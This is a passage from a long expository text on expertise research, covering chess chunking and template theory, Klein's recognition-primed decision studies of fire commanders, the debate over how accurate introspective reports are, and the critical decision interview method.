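The estimate assumes that players store patterns in roughly the way the program did, that short-term memory holds about seven of them, and that a pattern on different squares or in the other colour is a different pattern. It is also very sensitive to errors in measuring recall. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) describes a later simulation in which recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so going from 1,000 chunks to 10,000 improved recall as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Because recall rises so slowly, a small change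 in the recall score greatly changes the estimated number of chunks, and 50,000 is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Even if the number is right, learning the patterns may be a small part of becoming a master. In Simon's theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. At that rate, 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours, whereas Simon and Chase thought a high level of expertise required some 10,000 hours of practice and study. Players also have to come across the patterns, and they forget some of them. Gobet points out that they must also learn the moves and plans that go with the patterns, which a memory test doesn't measure.

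Holding, the advocate of search, thought that 2,500 chunks might be enough. He proposed that players store only the relations between the pieces, not the squares they stand on. For example, a castled king often stands behind a row of three pawns. White and Black can each have this arrangement on the left or right of the board, so Simon and Gilmartin would count four chunks where Holding would count one.

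Gobet and Simon replied that moving a pattern can change what it means. A white knight on c3, next to pawns on c4 and d4, controls eight squares. If the whole group moves two squares to the left, the knight is at the edge of the board and controls only four. Players have to know where a pattern is to know what they can do with it.

To test whether players store where a pattern sits on the board, Saariluoma cut positions into quarters. When he swapped two quarters of a board, players remembered the pieces in them even worse than pieces in random positions. But when he combined quarters from four different games, keeping each in its original place, players remembered the result about as well as a real position. The second experiment is more convincing, because players in the first could see that something was wrong with the swapped quarters and may have ignored them. The second experiment also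 shows that good recall doesn't depend on the position making sense as a whole.

Gobet and Simon used mirror images instead. Reversing a board from left to right preserves every attack and defence, so it should not impair recall if chunks contain only relations. They first tested this on a program whose chunks included exact squares. The program recalled an average of 65.4% of the pieces in normal positions and 53.3% in positions reversed from left to right, across memories of different sizes. It still recalled 63.2% when they swapped White's and Black's ends of the board, which leaves the kings on their usual wings. They then tested 25 players, who recalled the altered positions slightly but reliably worse than normal ones.

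These experiments show that players store at least some information about location, which undermines Holding's reason for reducing the estimate. They provide much less support for the figure of 50,000. In Gobet and Simon's simulation, the damage from left–right reversal stopped growing at about 2,500 chunks and stayed the same up to 70,000, so the size of the effect can't distinguish Holding's number from Simon and Gilmartin's. Since the players' losses were small, they may also store some patterns in a form that survives reversal, a possibility that Gobet and Simon accept.

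### The advantage on random boards

A chess player who has stored tens of thousands of patterns should occasionally find one on a random board by chance, and so recall random positions better than a beginner. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, looked for this advantage in 13 experiments that showed such positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group did better than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, which found that masters did no better than beginners, as psychology textbooks often report.

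Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a real position. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect such a small difference on their own. Guessing more does not explain the masters' extra pieces, since in Gobet and Simon's own experiments masters put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did.

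This result counts against the idea that masters remember positions only by understanding them, because there is nothing to understand in a random position. It fits the chunking theory better, and simulations with more chunks also recalled more of the random boards. But masters may also know the board itself better than novices do, which could help them remember pieces in any arrangement. They are faster or more accurate at tasks such as saying whether the square e4 is light or dark.

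### Larger chunks and templates

Chase and Simon tested only one master, who was in his forties and out of practice. Their players also often picked up several real pieces at once, so the number of pieces a hand could hold may have limited the size of the chunks they measured. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) repeated the study with 26 players on a computer, where they had to place each piece with separate mouse clicks.

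| Level (average Elo rating) | Real positions recalled | Random positions recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Masters (2453) | 92.0% | 19.0% |
| Experts (2148) | 57.1% | 13.8% |
| Class A (1869) | 32.2% | 12.4% |

Gobet and Simon's results supported the two-second boundary. After they subtracted the time players needed to move the mouse, 79.5% of the pauses within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1.1% of the pauses between glances. The relations between successive pieces also closely resembled those in the original study.

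The chunks, however, were much larger. The largest chunk a master recalled from a position averaged 16.8 pieces, compared with a typical figure of five for Chase and Simon's master. In a few cases a player rebuilt everything he remembered in one unbroken run. Players also recalled fewer chunks, about four per position counting single pieces, and masters recalled less than one chunk more than class A players. This mostly resolved the awkward result from 1973.

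It isn't certain that handling the pieces caused the smaller chunks in the earlier study. Chase and Simon mention getting the same results when players named the pieces aloud or wrote them on a diagram. To examine the question, Gobet and Clarkson's *Chunks in expert memory* tested the same 12 players on both a real board and a computer. Players generally recalled no more than three chunks, and on the computer the masters' chunks contained up to 15 pieces. Both findings differ from Chase and Simon's theory, which allowed for about seven chunks of at most five or six pieces.

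A master who relied on large chunks would need an enormous number of them, because a group of 15 pieces on exact squares will hardly ever occur twice. Gobet and Simon proposed that masters use templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. For an opening that a master often plays, the core might contain the pawns and the castled kings, while the slots record where a bishop and a rook are in this particular game. Players build a template over years of meeting similar positions, but can fill a slot in about a second. A template may also bring to mind the name of the opening and the plans that suit it.

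Templates also help explain why masters remember positions for so long. When Charness made players wait 30 seconds and do something else before rebuilding a position, their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even choosing a move in a different position reduced recall only slightly. If chunks stayed only in short-term memory, these tasks should have pushed them out. Masters can also look at four or five positions in a row and then rebuild them all fairly well. They could do this if each position required only one template, with the details stored in its slots.

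Gobet and Simon developed template theory partly to explain these results, so the results don't independently confirm it. The size of the chunks is a better test, because the older theory predicted something different. Researchers don't observe slots directly, but infer from a long run of quick placements of pieces that the player has a structure with fixed and variable parts.

### From a pattern to a move

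Chase and Simon extended this theory from how masters remember positions to how they play. They proposed that each chunk is the condition of a rule, so a move or plan comes to mind when a player recognises the chunk.

In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon give an example of what a group of pawns can suggest: a knight belongs in front of an isolated pawn. An isolated pawn is one with no pawn of its own colour on either neighbouring file (a file is a column of squares). The rule applies to a position that they used in their copying task:

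- White: king g1, queen d3, rooks c1 and e1, bishops b3 and d2, knight f3, pawns a2, b2, d4, f2, g2 and h2.
- Black: king g8, queen b8, rooks a8 and d8, bishops b7 and d6, knight f6, pawns a7, b6, e6, f7, g7 and h6.

Suppose it is Black's turn and White has an isolated pawn on d4, meaning that White has no pawns on the c-file or e-file. No white pawn can therefore drive a black piece away from d5, the square directly in front of the isolated pawn, and a piece there also stops the pawn from advancing. Written out, the rule would be: "If White has a pawn on d4 and none on the c-file or e-file, and a black knight can reach d5, consider moving the knight to d5." Black's knight on f6 can get there in one move, so the condition holds and the move comes to mind.

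The rule doesn't show that the move is good. White's bishop on b3 could then capture the knight, and Black would have to decide whether to recapture with the bishop on b7 or the pawn on e6. The knight would also stop guarding h7, a square next to Black's king that White's queen is aiming at. Chase and Simon suggested that the player imagines the position after the move and recognises patterns there too, and that these patterns bring further moves to mind.

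This example is unusually easy to state because chess books teach it. According to the theory, a master has thousands of such rules, most of them presumably more specific and never described in a book. The example also shows a limit of the method for finding chunks, which relies on the timing of placements as a player rebuilds a board. Part of the condition is that certain white pawns are missing, and the timing cannot reveal this because the player places nothing on empty squares. De Groot thought that the groups masters perceive sometimes include important empty squares.

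### How direct the evidence is

Most of the evidence for chunks comes from memory tasks, and remembering a position is different from choosing a move. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) try to answer several objections that Holding made to linking the two. Holding argued that most of the patterns Chase and Simon found consisted of pawns, which suggest few moves, and that the patterns were too small to be informative. Gobet and Simon reply that pawns largely determine where the other pieces belong, as the isolated pawn shows. They partly accept the objection about size, but later studies found larger chunks, which helps to answer it.

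Holding's best evidence is an experiment he published with Robert Reynolds in 1982. They showed players semi-random positions for a few seconds. Stronger players remembered these no better than weaker ones, but they searched more effectively when they had to find the best move. Their advantage in choosing moves apparently did not come from recognising more of the position.

Gobet and Simon answer that familiar patterns can appear later, in the positions that players imagine while they search. This is possible, since a few sensible moves can make a strange position more normal. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because if the position on the board has no familiar patterns, a defender can always say that they appeared in the imagined positions, which no memory test has covered. A fair test would need to measure what players recognise in those positions.

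Saariluoma found more direct evidence for the link in 1990. He gave players problems with two ways to force checkmate, one familiar and the other shorter but unusual, and they tended to choose the familiar one. A player who relied only on search, and looked at short solutions before long ones, should have found the shorter checkmate first. Familiarity therefore affects which moves players find. The experiment does not show that the familiar unit was a chunk of the kind that Chase and Simon measured.

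Charness followed one player, known as DH, whose rating rose from about 1600 to just over 2400 in nine years. Gobet reports that, on the same tests as before, DH chose moves faster and considered fewer of them, and did not search more. His chunks were larger and fewer. The theory predicts this, but DH was only one player, and nine years of practice could have improved his memory for positions and his choice of moves separately.

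Trevor Robbins and colleagues had chess players recall positions or choose moves while doing a second task. A visual and spatial task reduced recall by more than two-thirds and performance in choosing moves by about a third. A verbal task had very little effect on either. Remembering positions and choosing moves therefore seem to draw on some of the same mental resources, though players could use the same visual imagination to follow a calculation as to recognise a pattern.

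None of these studies first identified a player's chunks and then used them to predict which moves that player would consider. Researchers could test such predictions by changing one part of a pattern, such as moving the white pawn on b2 to c2 so that the pawn on d4 is no longer isolated, and checking whether the player still thought of the knight move. Recognition probably suggests moves to masters, but without this kind of evidence it is much less clear that the groups of pieces that appear in their recall are what prompt those moves.

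### What players say about their chunks

A chunk has specific content. Gobet and Simon's mirror-image program, for example, stored a common castled position as a white king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. Anyone who knows the names of the squares can write this pattern down, and anyone else can set it up on a board.

When De Groot and Gobet asked masters afterwards what they had seen in a position, the masters often named the type of opening or the main plans, but almost never mentioned groups of pieces that defended or attacked each other. De Groot and Gobet suggest that masters may find these groups too obvious to notice, or may have no words for many of them. Unaided report, sense (a), therefore leaves out most of what can be inferred from the timing of players' hand movements.

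Players do much better when someone asks the right question. In a study by Michelene Chi, players drew lines around the pieces they felt belonged together. Their drawings agreed fairly well with their earlier pauses when placing the pieces, which averaged about 1.5 seconds within a group and about three seconds between groups. Other researchers found that masters circled larger groups than weaker players did. The players evidently had some access to their chunks, although they would not have thought to mention them. This is close to sense (b), recovery by interview, except that the players drew their answers instead of putting them into words.

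Drawings and pauses both show which pieces a player sees as a group. They don't show what the player has learned to do on seeing that group, which would explain the choice of a move. Chase and Simon's analysis therefore only partly meets sense (c). It predicts much about the order in which a master will put the pieces back on the board, but (c) requires a rule that predicts the master's next move.

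## Fast decisions without comparing options

Chase and Simon thought that a familiar pattern brings a move to mind. A chess player can usually think the move over before playing it, but the officer in charge at a fire often has less than a minute to decide, and a bad choice can kill someone. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began asking such officers how they decide what to do.

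In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) found that fire commanders reported considering only one option most of the time. Standard models of decision making assumed that people list their options, rate each one on criteria such as speed and risk, and choose the one with the best total. Klein and his colleagues doubted that commanders had time for this and guessed that they would compare only two options, which they thought was a radical hypothesis.

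### Interviews with fire commanders

The 26 officers came from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis. Each had fought fires for at least 12 years, and the average was 23. They described 32 incidents that had challenged them: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went through them one by one. For each decision, they asked what the officer had known and wanted to achieve, which other options the officer had considered, and where someone less experienced might have gone wrong. Each interview took about two hours.

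The researchers then divided each incident into decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. This was difficult because the officers rarely felt that they had chosen between alternatives. If an officer couldn't think of any, the interviewers asked what a novice might have mistakenly tried, and sometimes they suggested options themselves. They identified 156 decision points, and commanders had made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute.

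The table shows how the commanders decided, with and without one unusual fire at an oil pumping station.

| How the commander decided | All incidents | Without the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 127 | 117 |
| Compared options | 18 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 156 | 134 |

Commanders recognised the situation in 81% of cases and compared options in under 12%. (Elsewhere Klein and colleagues count 16 comparisons, not 18, but this hardly changes the result.) Commanders almost always recognised the situation as one of a general type. The researchers had expected them to draw on particular fires they remembered, but found only three examples of this. In one, a commander saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen off a roof, and had the crowd moved back.

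When commanders did compare options, they usually based the choice on a single consideration. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could send the firefighter up the remaining side rails or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

Eight of the 18 comparisons come from the pumping station fire. A huge oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and crews from six small towns had never seen anything like it. They argued for days about what to do, and the fire burned for a week. This fits the idea that people compare options when they don't recognise the situation. But the crews were also deciding as a group, and people who disagree have to discuss the alternatives whether or not they are experts.

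### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues concluded that commanders usually make recognition-primed decisions. The commander recognises a situation as typical, thinks of the action that goes with it and, if there is time, checks that action by imagining it carried out. Klein describes the model more fully in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). In his account, recognising a situation gives the commander realistic goals, relevant cues, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action.

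A captain's response to a fire in a four-storey apartment building shows all four elements: goal, cue, expectation and action. He saw no smoke from outside, went down to the basement, and found flames in the laundry chute. He judged that the fire had only just started. His goal was to put it out quickly, and the important cue was how far it had climbed. He expected that his crews could get above it, so he sent them in with hoses to attack it from an upper floor.

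His expectation soon proved wrong. The crews reported that the fire had passed the first and second floors and reached the third. When the captain walked round to the front, he saw that it had spread along the fourth floor too. He now recognised a different kind of situation, in which the goal was to get people out. The front staircase, which had hardly mattered before, was now the escape route. He called for more crews to protect it, and they evacuated about twenty people.

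The model has three variants:

- In the simplest, the commander recognises the situation and takes the typical action immediately.
- In the second, the commander first imagines carrying out the action, finds no serious problem, and goes ahead.
- In the most complex, something goes wrong. The situation may be unfamiliar or an expectation may fail, in which case the commander looks for more information and reassesses. Or the imagined action may run into trouble, in which case the commander adjusts it or rejects it and tries the next most typical one.

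Klein and colleagues compare this imagining to progressive deepening, in which a chess player keeps returning to a favoured move and looking further ahead. They also connect the model to what Simon called satisficing, accepting the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A commander who works this way always has an action ready if time runs out, whereas one who compares options has to finish comparing them first.

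### A rescue above a highway

One of the two rescues shows the most complex variant. A lieutenant and his rescue squad found a woman lying semi-conscious across the metal supports of a highway sign after falling from an overpass. Two of his crew climbed out and held on to her. The lieutenant had to secure her before she slipped, and he considered four ways to do it, one after another.

The standard equipment was a Kingsley harness, which fastens from the front, but the woman was lying face down. The lieutenant imagined his crew turning her over and realised this would endanger both her and them. He also thought that fastening the harness from behind would strain her back, and tests the next day showed he was right. He rejected the harness and considered a Howd strap, also standard equipment, but it had the same problem. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but none was simple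 enough to explain to his crew.

Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It has only one buckle, and his crew could fasten it from behind. He ordered it brought out less than a minute after arriving, and he never compared two options with each other.

The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender and limp, so she slid through it. Another crew had raised a ladder from the road below and caught her. The lieutenant realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it, and firefighters no longer regarded rope as a main rescue tool. Satisficing can therefore fail in two ways: a commander may imagine an action inaccurately, as the lieutenant did with the belt, or may never think of a better option.

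### What the commanders could describe

The lieutenant could name all four options, put them in order and explain why he had rejected the first three. Other rescuers could check his reasons by trying the equipment themselves. But his account doesn't explain why he thought of a ladder belt and not a rope. In general, the commanders could describe their goals, the actions they considered and the problems they foresaw, but they had much less to say about how they recognised the situation.

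Some experts could describe part of their intuition. A fire captain was spraying water on flames in a house when he suddenly ordered his crew to leave. Within a minute, the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, which he had not suspected, and he attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". But he also told interviewers that the room was unusually hot and quiet, and that it had not cooled when he sprayed the water. Klein and colleagues infer that he was reacting to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together. On this reading, he could name the cues and say that something was wrong, but did not know what they indicated.

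It isn't clear how much of this he could have said on the day. The interview took place ten years after the fire. By then he knew about the basement, and knowing this may have taught him which of his impressions were important.

Even a commander who can name a cue may not be able to teach someone else to use it. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were reaching the source. A novice could learn this from a manual. Later, his crew reported that part of the roof felt spongy. He went up to check, because all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters, and then ordered everyone off. Klein and colleagues say there is no way to describe the feeling, and that firefighters learn it by walking on both solid and spongy roofs. The rule "leave if the roof feels spongy" is correct, but it only helps people who can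 already tell a spongy roof from a solid one.

The commanders' unaided reports (sense (a) of articulation) cover much of what happens after recognition, and interviews (sense (b)) can recover some of the cues behind that recognition. The spongy roof example suggests that naming a cue may not be enough to teach a novice (sense (d)), although nobody in this study tried to teach one.

### Did they really consider only one option?

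The 81% figure depends on how the researchers defined a decision point. They counted any point where they could identify two things the commander could have done, even if they had thought of one themselves. Klein and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as "largely inferential". If they had looked harder for alternatives to routine actions, they would probably have found more cases in which the commander considered only one option, which would have raised the percentage. They also did not formally measure whether different people would code an incident the same way, relying instead on colleagues to read and criticise each analysis.

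Later studies dealt with some of these problems. On reliability, Klein's 1993 chapter cites one study, in which coders agreed on 87% to 94% of cases. Among non-routine command decisions in difficult fires, the share that were recognition-primed was 58% for experienced commanders and 46% for novices. It was 51% for people managing forest fires, 42% for trainee tank commanders and 60% for design engineers, who were not short of time. These studies classified a decision as a comparison if the person showed any sign of having contrasted two options, even briefly. Recognition is therefore common in hard decisions, but 80% is too high as a general estimate.

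The difference of 12 percentage points between experienced and novice commanders could also have arisen by chance, since it comes from only 48 decisions by one group and 33 by the other. Novices evidently often act on the first option they think of too, so deciding this way doesn't show that someone is an expert.

Memory is another concern. Thirteen of the 32 incidents were more than a year old, and an officer could easily forget an option that had crossed their mind for two seconds. People can also be wrong about what influenced them. Klein and colleagues accept that introspection gives no direct access to mental processes. As a precaution, they asked what the officer had been seeing, hearing and thinking at that moment, rather than simply why the officer had done something, which invites speculation. They also looked first for rules and deliberate comparisons, and asked for other descriptions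 only when they found neither.

These precautions should have favoured the standard view of decision making, yet when the interviewers suggested alternatives, the officers firmly denied having considered them. The officers were probably not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear, since the researchers had expected them to compare options. Even so, Klein and colleagues offer the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model.

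None of this rules out comparisons that the officers were unaware of. Klein replies in *Decision Making in Action* that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof is on those who believe in unconscious comparison. He adds that people are unlikely to be able to apply analytical methods in less than a minute. The time limit is a good argument against slow, systematic weighing of options, but a much weaker one against a fast process in which several possible actions compete and only the winner reaches awareness. The model already assumes that recognition happens largely outside awareness, so we can't use an officer's denial to rule out comparison there. The interviews support only the narrower conclusion that experienced commanders seldom compare options consciously.

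### How good the first option is

The model also requires the first option to be reasonably good, or people who act on it will often fail. The fireground study can't test this because Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided, not whether they were right, and some of the officers had made mistakes. Testing is easier in chess because grandmasters and computers can score the moves.

*Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) was an early test. According to later researchers, it found that skilled players tend to think of moves in order of quality, starting with the strongest. The study did not separate positions that require immediate tactics from those that require long-term plans, or compare players with and without time pressure.

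Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed a similar process in sport, in which athletes think of options in order of how well each suits the situation, stop after a few, and choose the first. Handball players in their experiment chose their first option about 60% of the time. Those who came up with one or two options made better decisions than those who came up with five or six. The longer lists may not have caused the worse decisions, because a player who doesn't recognise the situation may doubt the first idea, list more options, and still choose badly.

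*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 chess players, of whom ten were masters (average Elo rating 2506), fourteen were experts (2227) and ten were advanced players (1659). Each player saw two tactical and two strategic positions. They had 15 seconds to write down the best move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, scored the moves from one to five.

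The masters' first moves were better than their second and third, as the theory predicts. The experts and advanced players showed no such pattern, though many of them listed too few moves for a good test. Masters also did as well in 15 seconds as after four more minutes, while the other two groups improved. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the study had only ten masters and four positions, and the difference between the groups in how much they gained from extra time was not statistically reliable. Vidulich and Tsang compared tournament games between the same grandmasters at a normal pace and in blitz, and found that the average loss per move was clearly larger in blitz.

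In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same positions to 92 players, aiming for an average rating below 2000. The first move players thought of scored slightly higher than later ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Players finally chose their first move only 37% of the time, compared with about 60% in the handball study. They chose it more often in strategic positions (47%) than in tactical ones (28%), where one mistake can lose the game.

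In both chess studies, stronger players tended to list more moves, although the researchers had predicted fewer. The difference was statistically reliable only in the 2026 study. In Gobet's Swiss study, by contrast, masters considered fewer candidates than class A players. The tasks may explain the different results, since Gobet's players were choosing a move, whereas players in the other two studies had to list alternatives against the clock. A strong player may be able to produce several good moves on request without considering all of them in a game.

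Another problem with these experiments is that the first move a player writes down may not be the first one that came to mind. Fifteen seconds is long enough for a master to think of two or three moves and pick the best. The masters' first moves could therefore look good partly because they quickly compared options, which they don't do according to the model. A better test would record moves as players think of them, for example by having them think aloud.

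Klein's model requires only that the first option be workable, so comparing first moves with later ones also isn't quite the right test of it. The scores are more useful, with three points for a move that keeps the position balanced and two for an inaccurate move that might cause problems. In the 2022 study, masters averaged 3.75 over their quick and final choices, which is comfortably good enough. The players in the 2026 study averaged only 2.32 for their quick choices. Raab and colleagues' own figures show this average rising to 2.93 when players had time to think, although they conclude that the intuitive choices were no worse than the deliberate ones. For players at this level, the first move that came to mind was often not good enough to play without checking.

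## What experts can say about their own judgments

Most of the evidence about how fire commanders make decisions comes from the commanders' own accounts. Psychologists had argued for years about how far to trust such accounts, and by 1980 they had two well-developed positions. Some held that people can't observe the causes of their own judgments and have to guess at them. Others held that people can accurately report whatever they were paying attention to, if someone asks in the right way.

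### Plausible causes and actual causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) took the first position in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

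Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation think of a sensible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, such as the knit or the weave, and then report it as their own reason. This feels like looking inward, but a stranger could come up with such a reason equally well.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by comparing people's reports with the guesses of others. Women read a long file about a candidate for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts between readers: whether the candidate was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader would soon meet the candidate. Each reader rated the candidate on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would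 influence their own judgments.

Since different women read different versions, the researchers could calculate how much each fact had influenced the ratings. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with these actual influences and with the outsiders' guesses.

| Rating | Reports and real influences | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
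| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers correctly reported which facts had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders also guessed correctly, since everyone knows which facts ought to matter for intelligence. The readers' reports about the other three ratings were almost worthless. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

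Each of these correlations covers only five facts, so the exact values mean little. Critics who re-analysed the data with different statistics found signs that the readers did have some access to their reasons. Two people can also reach the same answer in different ways, and *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises treating agreement with outsiders as evidence that people lack such access. It also argues that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenter expected. Nisbett and Wilson admit that shoppers may have denied an effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

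Nisbett and Wilson expected professionals to be fairly accurate about their own judgments, but only because they have learned rules for making them. A clinical psychologist who says that a high score on the schizophrenia scale influenced a diagnosis may just be repeating what the textbook recommends. The outsider test is still a good way to check such reports. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking experts, before they see any cases, how they weigh each piece of information, or asking a stockbroker how the stockbroker next door weighs it. If those answers predict the expert's judgments as well as the expert's later report does, the expert could have given that report without self-knowledge.

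They also listed causes that people are especially likely to miss. One is something that fails to happen, such as a friendly remark that a person doesn't make. Another is nonverbal behaviour, because we have few words for posture or tone of voice.

### Reporting what was in mind

Ericsson and Simon defended the second position in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). Simon also defined intuition as recognition, and Anders Ericsson later became a leading researcher on expertise. They argued that people can report the few items they are attending to, which are in short-term memory, but can't report steps in their thinking that never pass through it.

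Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head briefly holds intermediate results in mind, such as the carried 3 and the 315 from 7 times 45, and can say each one aloud. But most adults who add 3 and 4 simply remember the answer, so they have no intermediate steps to report.

Like the addition, recognition leaves only its result in short-term memory, and it may take only a twentieth to a tenth of a second. Practice has a similar effect on other kinds of thinking by making a beginner's deliberate steps automatic. Ericsson and Simon therefore expect that a novice can sometimes report steps that an expert no longer can.

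Ericsson and Simon also distinguished thinking aloud from explaining. If people only say what is already in their minds, they may slow down a little, but their thinking should follow the same course. If they have to give reasons, they must think of things they would otherwise have ignored, and this can change what they do. In a study that Ericsson and Simon describe, psychologists made two series of clinical judgments, and some had to explain their judgments during the second. Those who explained took two or three times as long, and formulas fitted to their judgments in one series predicted their judgments in the other less accurately than was the case for colleagues who worked silently. Explaining had apparently changed how they used the information.

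Ericsson and Simon thought Nisbett and Wilson's evidence mostly came from asking the wrong questions. In one study, an interviewer told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. Participants couldn't answer from memory because they hadn't compared themselves with the average while taking the shocks. Other questions were hypothetical, or came too late for people to remember what they had been thinking.

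The two sides also disagreed about an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he kept asking. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did mention the hint. The others said the solution came to them all at once, as one would expect if the hint led directly to recognition.

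But Maier also gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the real one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. This supports Nisbett and Wilson, because the twirling weight looks more like the solution than a moving cord does. It also means some of the people who correctly mentioned the real hint may have been guessing.

The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, what they plan, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. On both accounts, therefore, a chess master should be able to report the moves in a calculation but not how a promising capture came to mind. Similarly, the rescue lieutenant in Klein's study could report imagining his crew turning the woman over. A nurse can report that a baby looks ill, but she can name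 the features that made it look ill only if she noticed them separately.

Ericsson and Simon differ from Nisbett and Wilson over the reasons that experts give. According to Ericsson and Simon, a fire commander can accurately say "I rejected the harness because it fastens at the front" if he had that thought during the rescue. Nisbett and Wilson would ask whether a firefighter who had only heard about the rescue would have given the same reason.

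### Whether thinking aloud changes the thinking

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. They combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke while doing a task and people who did it silently, with almost 3,500 participants in total. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance, with a correlation of −0.03. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. All kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

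Thinking aloud can therefore provide information about a judgment without distorting it much. For example, psychologists use trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and usually assume that anyone who answers correctly has stopped to reflect. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), 201 people thought aloud while answering such questions. Most of the correct answers involved reflection, but some did not, which no one could have learned from the answers alone.

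The meta-analysis doesn't show that think-aloud protocols are complete, and de Groot's protocols showed little about why players considered particular moves. Because explaining improves performance, an expert who explains a judgment carefully may be describing a better judgment than they would have made intuitively.

### The critical decision method

A nurse can't easily think aloud during an emergency, so researchers usually have to ask afterwards. They use structured interviews about specific incidents, known generally as cognitive task analysis, to find the cues and decisions behind skilled work. One of the best-known forms is the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues developed from their interviews with fire commanders. This is articulation in sense (b), where an interviewer draws out what the expert would not have volunteered.

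The method grew out of the psychologist John Flanagan's research on pilots in the Second World War. He asked pilots returning from combat to recall a time when they had felt acutely disoriented and say what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. Ericsson and Simon prefer asking about a specific occasion to asking how people generally do something, because a general question encourages people to make up a theory.

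The interview has four main parts:

1. **Choose an incident.** It should be unusual and have depended on the expert's own skill. Research on Flanagan's technique suggests that people remember unusual events at work more accurately and completely than routine ones.
2. **Build a timeline.** After hearing the whole story, the interviewer puts the events in order and marks each point where the expert's view of the situation changed.
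3. **Probe the cues.** At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard, knew and expected.
4. **Ask about a novice.** The interviewer asks what someone with less experience would have missed or done wrong. This can bring out cues that the expert considers too obvious to mention.

Militello used the method with nurses who care for newborns at risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. She asked each nurse for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease, then one in which the nurse had suspected it wrongly, and then one the nurse had missed. This is better than collecting only successes, because a cue that appears as often in false alarms as in correct suspicions is of little use.

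The disease is hard to detect because nearly all of its early signs also appear at some point in healthy babies. Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs without separating early from late. Militello used the interviews to draw up a simple set of rules. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or milk left in the stomach, should make the nurse suspicious. If a baby has at least two of these and also shows signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, the nurse should usually call a doctor or the charge nurse. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, needs immediate attention.

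Two people who separately coded a sample of the interviews agreed well about which cues the nurses had mentioned. But Militello was surprised to find few differences between 14 highly experienced nurses and five with about two years in intensive care. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn these strategies. Another possibility is that the interviews captured what nurses on these wards teach each other but missed some of what the best nurses have learned for themselves. *From beginner to expert*, which used group interviews and observation, found that critical care nurses at four levels of skill noticed and responded to different things.

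The critical decision method follows Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask about specific events, but it often asks months or years later, when the expert's thoughts are no longer in short-term memory. Questions about cues also encourage people to fill gaps in their memory with whatever seems likely, which is a serious weakness when the expert already knows the outcome.

### The nurses who could tell that a baby was ill

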